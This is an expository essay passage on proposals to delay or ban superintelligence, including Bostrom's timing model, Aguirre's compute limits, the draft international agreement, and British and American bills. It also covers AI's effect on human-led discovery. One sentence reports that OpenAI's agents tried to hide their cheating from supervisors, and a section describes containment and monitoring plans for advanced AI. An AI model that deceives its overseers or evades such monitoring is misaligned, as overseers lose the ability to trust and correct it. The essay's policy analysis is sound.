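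In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the missing generations, and also says that Bostrom counts people's well-being but mostly ignores what they want. He thinks the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately.

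Häggström also complains that the paper never mentions consent. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence, though he doesn't insist on unanimity. This answers the surgery comparison, because surgeons don't operate on patients who haven't agreed. Requiring consent would also give a say to people who fear displacement, even if the machine were safe. A supporter of speed might reply that nobody has asked dying patients to consent to a ban either. But launching a superintelligence would impose a new danger on everyone, which is usually harder to justify than failing to remove an old one.

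His remaining complaint is that Bostrom can disown the paper's conclusions as mere results of a person-affecting view, while readers take them as advice. The complaint has some merit, because Bostrom says the analysis implies no policy, then offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical upshot. In the PDF, he also writes that "it becomes clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, without repeating the restrictions. He softens "clear" to "plausible" in the online version.

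### The same patients

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, accept that superintelligence could in principle cure the diseases of ageing. They argue in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that delay would cause no extra deaths, because a rushed superintelligence would kill the patients it was meant to save.

This reply works only if catastrophe is nearly certain. At a risk of 50%, an early launch would give the patient an even chance, far better than dying of cancer. But Bostrom's own simplest model supports their conclusion if the risk is high enough. At 99%, the best choice is never to launch if safety research makes no progress, and to wait 35.5 years if it lowers the risk by 1% a year. Much of their disagreement with Bostrom is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence is and how quickly people can make it safer, and no model of this kind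 can settle those questions.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that medicine can advance without superintelligence, through gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI built for narrow medical tasks. People about to die could have their brains preserved until doctors can revive them. This is a gamble, because nobody has yet revived a preserved human brain, but it endangers nobody else. In the discussion of his paper, Bostrom says there is at least a somewhat decent chance that present methods already preserve brains well enough. He doubts that many people would use them, because hardly anyone has so far.

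Bostrom agrees that better medicine would change the best date for superintelligence. If people became confident that a treatment would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, they might do well to wait 50 years. Five years at today's death rate followed by 45 at a tenth of it would mean roughly as many deaths as 9.5 years at today's rate.

The effect is smaller in his full model because he discounts the future and expects safety research to slow down. With human-level AI available today at a 50% risk, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years if deaths fell to the level he assumes superintelligence would bring. Halving the discount rate to 1.5% would lengthen the pause to 14.9 years.

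Bostrom gives no probability for such a breakthrough, although he estimates or varies almost everything else. He thinks it is more likely if human-level AI is still several decades away. He expects that weaker AI would not reduce deaths quickly, because clinical trials would slow it down. If he is wrong about this, far fewer people would die because of a delay. People who want more time for human discovery therefore have a strong reason to support research on ageing, since it could reduce the number of deaths that a delay would cause.

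## The case for capable tools without superintelligence

Research on ageing could make heavy use of AI without anyone building a superintelligence. Under this middle position, developers would build machines that make scientists better at their work, but not machines that would replace them. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes the most detailed case for it. Its author, Anthony Aguirre, is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, though the views in the essay are his own. Most of his reasons concern safety and the concentration of power, but he also objects to a future in which everything goes well and machines "think for us, plan for us, decide for us, and create for us". He says people would then be like spoiled children.

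### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre also finds "human-level" too vague to be useful, and rates AI systems on three properties instead:

- **Autonomy** is independence of action. It is strong if a system can carry out long or complicated tasks in the real world without much human oversight, as a self-driving car does.
- **Generality** is breadth. It is strong if a system can do many things that nobody specifically trained it to do, and can learn new ones. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, qualifies.
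- **Intelligence** is competence. It is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold qualifies, although it can do only one kind of task.

Each property is fairly manageable without the other two. A chess program makes moves nobody can foresee, but it can only play chess. A general system that isn't autonomous does nothing until somebody uses it, and people can correct an autonomous system that is less competent than they are. A machine with all three properties could do a person's whole job unaided. It could also pursue goals its owners never gave it, and they might not be able to stop it. Aguirre compares an ordinary tool to a chainsaw, which is dangerous if people handle it badly, and a machine with all three properties to a pet tiger.

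He uses "full AGI" for a system that combines all three properties and performs essentially every intellectual task at least as well as the top human experts. This is a higher standard than human-level general AI, since no single person is a top expert at everything, but a lower standard than superintelligence.

The scheme addresses the fear of losing control better than the fear that machines will displace people from discovery. Good's oracle, which answers the hardest questions in science but acts only when asked, is general and intelligent but not autonomous. Aguirre counts "smart and general passive 'oracles'" among the tools worth building, yet Good expected such a machine to leave human scientists in a secondary role. People would still choose the questions, but the machine could find all the answers. Aguirre wants people to be "deeply and centrally involved" in whatever a tool does,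 and he would limit how powerful any tool could become.

### How the limits would work

The limits apply to computation, because the most capable AI needs enormous amounts of it and officials can count it more easily than they can measure ability. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Aguirre would allow at most 10²⁷ operations to train a system and 10²⁰ per second to run it.

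GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the first limit would allow a system trained with fifty times as many. GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second to produce text at the speed of human thought, and the second limit is about 33,000 times that. But models that reason at length before answering use far more. By Aguirre's estimate, OpenAI's o3 would have had to run at roughly the second limit to solve a set of abstract puzzles as fast as a competent person.

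The training total counts the operations used to prepare data and to train any larger model that helped teach the system. Otherwise a company could train a giant model with 10²⁸ operations, use it to train a small one, and report only the operations used on the small one.

Enforcement would rely on the chips. Only a few companies design or make the most advanced ones, and they could build in a lock that stops a chip from working unless a regulator regularly renews its permission. The regulator could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a monitoring station. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the station.

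Aguirre proposes that the United States first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed the limit. Within about a year, it would require them to register every run above 10²⁵ operations. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and any other country that makes advanced chips. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear programmes, could later raise or lower the limit.

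Systems under the limits would face stricter rules the more of the three properties they had:

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one, such as AlphaFold or GPT-4 | No requirement | Possibly proof of safety, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved proof of safety and independent audits |
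| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Guarantees of safety and control, including an off switch that nobody can remove |
| Above either computation limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The plan prohibits only systems above the limits, and a company could in principle get permission to build full AGI. Aguirre hopes that liability would deter most companies from building it. A company that built a system strong in all three properties would be liable for any harm the system caused, even if the company had not been negligent, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases.

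### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

A year after the essay, a much broader coalition took up the idea that AI should be a tool. Its members drafted 33 principles at several workshops and ratified them in New Orleans, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). They published the principles in March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

The signatories want people to stay in control of AI and be able to switch off any powerful system promptly. They repeat the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public buy-in. They also want companies to label AI-generated content, test chatbots before release as drug makers test drugs, and pay for the harm their systems do. They would never grant an AI legal personhood.

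The supporters are an unusual political mix. They include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The American Federation of Teachers, evangelical leaders, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the economist Daron Acemoğlu also signed. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed too, along with an association of audiobook narrators, whose work AI can already imitate.

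The preamble of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* describes a "race to replace" people, first as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions" and then in most jobs. The declaration's alternative is AI tools that "amplify rather than diminish human potential". But none of its 33 principles mentions science, invention or art. The closest are that AI should empower its users rather than enfeeble them, and that major changes to work and society need democratic support. The condition that superintelligence have public buy-in may do more for human-led innovation than either of these principles, because voters could reject even a safe superintelligence if they didn't want it to take over discovery.

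It is unclear how many people would accept slower cures to keep human scientists in the lead. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 80% of 1,004 likely American voters preferred a future in which AI serves people and does not replace them, and 10% preferred fast progress with few rules. The first option also promised protection for children, strong privacy rights and accountable companies. Voters may have chosen it for those reasons, and the result is weak evidence of whether they would accept slower cures.

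### A benefit from a narrow system

Aguirre argues that tools could deliver almost everything people want from AI and that "we may lose surprisingly little" by stopping there. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a good example. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Biologists had spent decades working out these shapes by experiment, and AlphaFold's developers trained it on the results. The program also compares a protein with its relatives in other species, because two positions in the chain that tend to change together probably touch when it folds. In a 2020 competition that used unpublished shapes, many of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as experiments.

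This was possible because researchers had a fixed question, a large stock of solved examples, and a clear way to score each answer. Aguirre thinks developers could train a narrow AI to beat people at nearly any well-defined task that someone can score. Such training may not take much computation. He estimates that AlphaFold's used a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4's, about five million times below his limit.

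Even a narrow tool displaces some people. Crystallographers used to spend years working out the shape of a single protein, and AlphaFold can now predict one in minutes. But AlphaFold can't go on to do the rest of biology, so crystallographers can move to problems it doesn't solve.

### Benefits that need a general system

Many other promised benefits resemble predicting protein shapes, in that researchers can check the answers against past cases. Examples include predicting whether a molecule will damage the liver, forecasting the weather and finding tumours on scans. But deciding which theory of ageing to test first calls for a somewhat general system, because nobody has thousands of solved examples to train on and the relevant clue may be in a paper from another field.

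Scientists already want such systems. Biologists now acknowledge using general language models almost as often as specialised tools like AlphaFold, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. They use these models, none of which is a superintelligence, for tasks such as reviewing literature, writing and coding. This counts against relying on narrow AI alone, but not against Aguirre's position, since he would keep general tools.

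Tools probably can't match the speed that some people expect from superintelligence. The century of biology in a decade that Amodei describes would take about 60 times today's research effort, with machines doing nearly all of it. If people have to make every important decision, the time they take will limit the pace, just as slow-growing cells do in a laboratory. If those decisions take up 10 weeks of a 100-week project, even tools that did everything else instantly would make it only ten times as fast, though that would still be an enormous gain over today's research.

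Aguirre admits that curing all diseases would take longer this way and calls this "a real cost", but argues that people can wait until superintelligence is safe and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". At 62 million deaths a year, however, about 620 million people, or one in thirteen of those now alive, would die during a ten-year wait. His claim is therefore more convincing about which benefits tools could bring than about when they would arrive.

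### A limit that may come too late

For someone who wants people to go on making discoveries, the more serious problem is how much the limits would still allow AI to do. AI well short of superintelligence already does work that researchers valued doing themselves. In 2026, AI proved conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the problems in a physics set, each of which would take an expert about a day.

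Our World in Data reports an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for training GPT-6 Astra, the highest for any model with an estimate and just under Aguirre's limit. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that these estimates cover a model's main training and fine-tuning. Aguirre would also count data preparation, which might put GPT-6 Astra over, since another 7% would be enough to exceed the limit. Many of the newest leading models have no estimate.

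But other leading models are well within the limit. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) and a reply there report that Anthropic has said most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used no more than 10²⁶ operations. The reply adds that the company's strongest models may have used more. Even so, a company can evidently reach or approach the frontier with a tenth of the operations the limit allows.

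Aguirre foresaw much of this. He calls a computation limit a blunt instrument that won't prevent socially disruptive AI "unless it is quite low", and he expects AI to displace a great deal of labour even if the limits hold. He also writes that "there's no need to build AI with which we can't compete", but a mathematician whose problem a model has just solved already faces such AI.

The same limit would also permit more capable AI each year. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If general AI improved at that rate, in five years developers could do with 10²⁵ operations what takes 10²⁷ today. Machines could then take over more of a scientist's work without anyone breaking the rules, unless the international agency kept lowering the limit.

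How much this matters depends on which part of discovery a person values. People who most want to prove a theorem first have already lost a good deal, but those who care about choosing the problems have lost less, because in 2026 AI was still much worse than experienced researchers at judging research proposals. A limit that actually held AI at its present level could still be worth having for people who value that choice.

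### Lower limits and rules within fields

Governments could set the limit lower. It would have to be below 10²⁶ training operations, and perhaps as low as 10²⁵, to exclude models like those that now do research mathematics. The lower figure is half of what GPT-4 took but 50,000 times what AlphaFold took, so biologists could still predict protein shapes. But they would lose future general models that could read the literature and write code for them, so patients might wait longer for drugs.

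A lower limit on training also wouldn't remove models that companies have already trained. Aguirre warns that it is "exceedingly difficult to roll back" an ability once it has spread, because AI is software that people can copy. Governments would also have to restrict the use of existing models, which would take tools away from people who depend on them. And they would have to watch many more companies, since far more can afford 10²⁵ operations than 10²⁷.

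Each field could instead make its own rules about AI, so that mathematicians could protect their work without delaying cancer research. A mathematics department could reserve some problems for students, and a journal could refuse a proof that no person can explain. Shared norms of this kind have some support. The Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page had 4,443 names by July 2026. One signatory, Luis Miguel Iglesias-Albarrán, commented that mathematical results gain their meaning from people who can challenge them, understand why they are true and take responsibility for how they use them.

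A field that reserves problems for people gets some of its answers later. Mathematicians can often accept the delay, but oncologists could hardly justify leaving a promising treatment for a student to find. Rules within fields would therefore protect human discovery mainly where few people outside the field need the results.

Even there, the rules wouldn't bind AI companies, any more than Heidari and Mohseni's would. A journal can reject an AI-generated proof, but if the company that built the AI posts the proof online, no student can be the first to find it. To prevent this, companies would have to agree to leave certain problems alone, and mathematicians have little to offer them in return.

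## What the proposed bans and pauses would forbid

Mathematicians cannot make AI companies hold back, but governments could, and researchers, campaigners and legislators have drafted several proposals for doing so. They fear machines that nobody can control, and they disagree about which machines those are and when companies should be allowed to build them. None of them set out to protect mathematicians, but their choices affect how long people go on leading discovery, though mostly by accident. As of December 2026, no country has adopted any of the proposals.

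### From six months to an open-ended ban

The first well-known proposal was a modest one, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It asked laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any AI more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model. The signatories, who included Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories refused. The letter did not need to define superintelligence because it used an existing model as its limit. The large laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

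In October 2025, the institute replaced the fixed period with conditions. Its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in. The accompanying announcement by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement names no agency, penalty or limit on computation, so a government acting on it would have to decide these itself.

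The words "not lifted before" mean that both conditions must be met before the ban can end, but they don't require it to end then. A government could keep the ban longer, for example to let its scientists go on leading research, although it would then be overruling a public that had accepted superintelligence. Russell, who signed the statement, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That description fits the condition on safety better than the one on public acceptance.

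Tens of thousands of people have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired American admiral Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Hardin also reports an American poll in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. In the same poll, 73% favored robust regulation of AI, and only 5% supported the present unregulated development.

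Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because people who don't support the status quo may only want some rules, or may have no opinion. The 64% is better evidence of support for a ban, but it concerns safety. People who would wait for scientists to agree have not said whether they would want superintelligence after that.

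### Counting operations and chips

Scher and colleagues worked out how governments could enforce such a prohibition. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, and their draft agreement dates from November 2025. They define superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", but inspectors would not have to decide whether a system met that definition. They would count the operations used to train it:

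| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. It would forbid training another GPT-4, which took about twenty times as many operations as the limit allows. GPT-6 Astra took more than nine hundred times as many. Biologists could still train another AlphaFold without telling anyone, because AlphaFold took about a fiftieth of the lower threshold, by Aguirre's estimate.

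The limits would be useless if companies or armies could train models in secret. A coalition led by the United States and China would therefore check compliance in several steps:

1. Intelligence agencies and police find the AI chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and tips from whistleblowers.
2. Inspectors follow new chips from the few factories that make them, so that nobody can divert them to a secret site.
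3. Owners move their chips to monitored facilities. Outside these, nobody may gather computing power greater than that of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Inspectors in the facilities check whether the chips are running existing models, which is allowed, or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this work.
5. Where the coalition has approved a training run, inspectors check that it uses only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign that somebody had done forbidden research.

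Some arithmetic helps explain the third step. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ training operations a second, so sixteen running at full speed would reach the lower threshold in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper one, the prohibited limit. A small laboratory could do modest experiments freely.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better AI algorithms, because better algorithms would weaken their limit, as they would Aguirre's. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take less than 10²⁴ in six and a half years. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

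They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make the agreement last. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Exceptions would allow useful narrow systems, such as self-driving cars. The research restrictions would be an awkward way to protect human-led innovation, because they would forbid some scientists to make discoveries in their own field.

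The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement and can change its limits. Members would use diplomacy and sanctions against violators, and could take stronger measures to disrupt a project that continued.

The halt could last for decades. The conditions for ending it might include a research field that has succeeded for years at making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think five years might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard the technical problem is.

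They consider even a 10% risk of human extinction unacceptable, and their other reasons do not include the end of human discovery. The draft would leave existing AI in use, so mathematicians would still have to compete with the models that companies trained before it took effect.

That allowance may already be too generous by the draft's own standards. Scher and colleagues write that if a trained model can automate much of AI research, governments must control how people use it as well as what they train. METR's finding that AI agents now greatly speed up research at Anthropic suggests that such a model is at least closer than in 2025. No government backs the draft. Scher and colleagues recognise that the political will is missing, and suggest starting with measures that build trust and make development more transparent.

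### Postponing superintelligence to 2040

One plan for a shorter delay would let AI improve almost all the way to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

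Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the plan, explains how it would work. The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down existing ones. The project thinks they could find 98.5% of these. They would then move the chips to data centres that each side can inspect. Existing companies would keep training models there, under a capability limit that both countries would raise at the same time.

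In the scenario, the ceiling on AI capability stops rising in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human minds. AI systems at that level then do most of the research needed to make stronger ones safe. The safeguards include data centres the systems cannot escape, other AI systems that watch them, and human monitors who examine anything suspicious. Around 2040, if people are very confident that the systems have the right goals, people give them the most basic powers of the state, such as control of nuclear weapons, and leave ordinary policy to human governments. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, although the blogger would wait until 2100 if needed.

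The project wants to move fairly quickly because it expects the conditions for a deal to worsen. Countries tend to abandon arms agreements, cheaper training would make secret efforts harder to detect, and the missing 1.5% of chips could eventually support a dangerous system. The project estimates that a secret effort with that many chips would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage.

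Kokotajlo and his colleagues want a delay because they worry about loss of control over AI, concentration of power, mass job losses and governments having too little time to respond, according to Axios' *First look*. But the plan would do little for people who want to keep their work. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that in the scenario, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. AI systems at the level of human geniuses also cure diseases and take over much of the research.

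The plan shows how delaying superintelligence can differ from delaying the displacement of human researchers. In the scenario, people get ten more years without superintelligence, but machines take over most research about five years into that period. An advocate of human-led innovation would need a much lower ceiling.

No government has adopted the plan, though some politicians are aware of its ideas. Vice President JD Vance read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project.

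### A British ban based on national security

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted the bill using its own definition of superintelligence, which is based on damage to national security. The bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligence, or to recklessly take a substantial risk of developing one.

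Waiting to see whether a system meets this definition would be unsafe, so the draft also covers steps towards it. The Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing and domestic security, would monitor the supply of computing power and set precautions against improving AI's ability to break into computer networks, manipulate people, acquire money, and develop dangerous technology such as biological weapons. The draft sets no limit on training operations, but it would forbid efforts to make AI carry out AI research without a person approving each stage in advance.

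The effect on medicine would depend partly on whether a company deliberately improved a dangerous ability. Suppose it trains a general AI to design drugs by itself. The same training might make the AI better at designing poisons, so the company would have to follow the prescribed precautions, such as filtering the training data. The Home Secretary would have to keep the burden of these precautions in proportion to the risk. But if the company deliberately improved the AI's ability to make chemical weapons, it could not defend itself by showing that the work aimed at "benefits of any kind" or was part of research for another purpose.

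Inspectors could enter company premises and test AI systems, and the Home Secretary could order a company to stop an activity. An individual who built a superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and courts would normally order the destruction of its models. The ban has no end date or condition for lifting it, so it would last until Parliament repealed it. It would apply only to activities in the United Kingdom, but the government would have to seek a worldwide ban.

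Sobel's reasons were control and sovereignty. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes his warning that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He also told Parliament that ordinary AI promises "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity".

The bill has little chance of becoming law. It is a private member's bill, meaning a legislator introduced it without the government, and such bills rarely get enough parliamentary time to pass. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government does not consider the ban the "right approach", although it is exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

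### An American ban and a pause

The American bill comes closer to banning machines because they surpass people. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September covered AI that only matches people, as well as AI that somebody could "easily" modify to reach that level. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI, Axios reports. If Brockman was right, the bill as summarized would have banned a product that people were already using.

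The bill introduced on 23 September no longer covers systems that only match human abilities, unless they could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Cappelletti (2026) reports this second test, which resembles the British one, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

The bill would temporarily pause the training of models that use 10²⁵ operations or more. Training GPT-6 Astra took nearly a hundred times that many, so the pause would stop every leading company from training frontier models. Once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready and the pause ended, a company would need a federal charter, would have to submit its plans before development, and would need approval to release a system.

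How the bill treats earlier warning signs could matter almost as much as how it defines superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons. Stan, by contrast, describes self-modification as a sign the department should watch for. If Roll Call's stricter account is right, the bill could cover AI already in use, because OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors.

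Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

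Sanders argues that companies are already losing control of their products and that a few rich men should not decide humanity's future. He also fears an accident as bad as Chernobyl, or a pandemic. Some people in the industry agree that a ban is necessary. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, told Cappelletti that the most likely outcome of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

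Casar said the pause would not cover all AI, and he looked forward to "medical breakthroughs" from the technology. Neither he nor Sanders appears to have asked whether people or AI should make those breakthroughs.

The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. President Donald Trump opposes this approach. He told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call, and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The bill was always unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

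### Slowing down without a ban

Many people who build advanced AI want governments to be able to slow it down but have not endorsed a ban. On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter has since reached 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

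Pacing the Frontier (2026) asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to use those tools yet. The letter forbids nothing, does not define superintelligence and sets no date. The signatories are concerned that AI may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control the results. They want a way to slow down together because each company and country is afraid to slow down alone.

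Some would go further than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that people "must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants laboratories to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. Shantanu Jain, also at OpenAI, cites AI's "frontier math breakthroughs" as a sign of how fast it is moving, but does not mention that mathematicians might have wanted to make those breakthroughs themselves.

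Amodei set out a more definite plan in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and that lets the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

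If superintelligence were five large steps away, with a wait at each step, the waits would delay it by 300 to 450 days in total, provided that companies could not use the time to catch up in other ways. That could be very useful for testing models for dangerous behaviour. But human scientists would gain only about a year, and companies' existing models could keep doing research throughout.

The plan is not law as of December 2026. Axios reported that month, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The accusation has some merit because Amodei runs one of those companies, Anthropic, and a large company can afford compliance more easily than a new competitor. But the proposed waits would also delay Anthropic's own strongest models.

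### What the proposals would do for human discovery

The reasons given for these proposals include almost nothing about human discovery. The draft international agreement, the British draft and the American summary do not appeal to discovery, creativity or achievement. Sobel and Casar mention science and medicine only as fields that AI can help. The 2023 letter includes a related question, whether people should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", but that concern could apply to carpenters as much as to chemists.

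The October 2025 statement doesn't mention human-led innovation either. Among its supporters, Prince Harry wanted AI to "serve humanity, not replace it", and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI needs to "imitate humans". The institute listed the erosion of dignity among the dangers. These concerns would fit an argument for human-led innovation, but the announcement doesn't make one. Aguirre's essay and the Pro-Human AI Declaration come somewhat closer, since they object to machines that create for people or replace them as creators.

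A proposal could still protect human discovery by accident. Suppose a company wants to use 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train an AI that proves theorems better than any mathematician but can do nothing else. The draft by Scher and colleagues, which has the lowest computing limit, would prohibit it because of its size. The American bill probably would not, since the system excels in only one domain and falls below the threshold for the pause. The British definition would not cover it either, because a machine that only proves theorems could not overpower the police.

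The American bill would permanently ban a general AI slightly better than people at most research, even if every expert agreed that it was safe. This would protect human-led innovation more than a ban that ends when the safety problem is solved. But once the pause was over, companies could get approval for AI just below the bill's definition, and that AI might take over much of scientists' work.

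The British rule on automated research comes closest to requiring people to lead. Legislators could extend it from AI research to chemistry, but this might slow drug discovery. A person could also approve every stage without understanding the chemistry.

The table compares the proposals as they stood in December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Definition of superintelligence | What would end it | Enforcement | Main reasons | Status |
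|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause letter, 2023 | Training AI more powerful than GPT-4 | None | At least six months | Laboratories, or governments if they refused | Loss of control, propaganda, lost jobs | Laboratories did not pause |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | No earlier than scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in | Not specified | Loss of control, extinction, lost freedom and dignity | Tens of thousands of signatures, no legal force |
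| Draft international agreement, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some AI research | Substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | Reliable safety methods and controls on misuse, perhaps after decades | Coalition led by the United States and China | Extinction, war, misuse | Researchers' draft |
| AI Futures Project plan, 2026 | AI above a ceiling that rises to the best human level | Beyond the best human minds | Confidence that AI has the right goals, around 2040 | United States and China, inspecting each other | Loss of control, concentrated power, lost jobs | Nonprofit's recommendation |
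| British bill, 2026 | Superintelligence, and automated AI research without staged human approval | Able to damage national security seriously by defeating the authorities | Repeal | Home Secretary and inspectors | National security, loss of control | Introduced without government support |
| American bill, 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time development of AI trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | Exceeds people in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Repeal for the ban, a working department with rules for the pause | New federal department | Loss of control, catastrophe, corporate power | Introduced, unlikely to pass |
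| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Nothing yet | None | Not applicable | Future international tools | AI research that outruns understanding and control | 1,171 signatures |
| Amodei's plan, 2026 | Training that the government blocks as too risky, and immediate use of much stronger models to build the next | None needed | Waits of perhaps 60 to 90 days between models | Government and outside evaluators | Risks from rapid progress | Proposal for legislation |

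## What happened to human discovery in mathematics in 2026

None of these proposals took effect in 2026, so AI companies could work on any mathematical problem they liked. Between May and November, AI settled questions that had been open for 80, 90 and 167 years. The systems were already better than people at much of what mathematicians do, though none was a superintelligence. Mathematics is the best test of whether machines displace human discoverers or help them.

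### From dots on paper to moving fluids

The first famous result of the year concerned the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs of dots can be exactly one centimetre apart when a given number of dots are drawn on a sheet of paper. A hundred dots in a ten-by-ten grid give 180 such pairs, and cleverer arrangements give more. Erdős conjectured that in the best arrangement, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of dots. AI disproved this in May 2026, as the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

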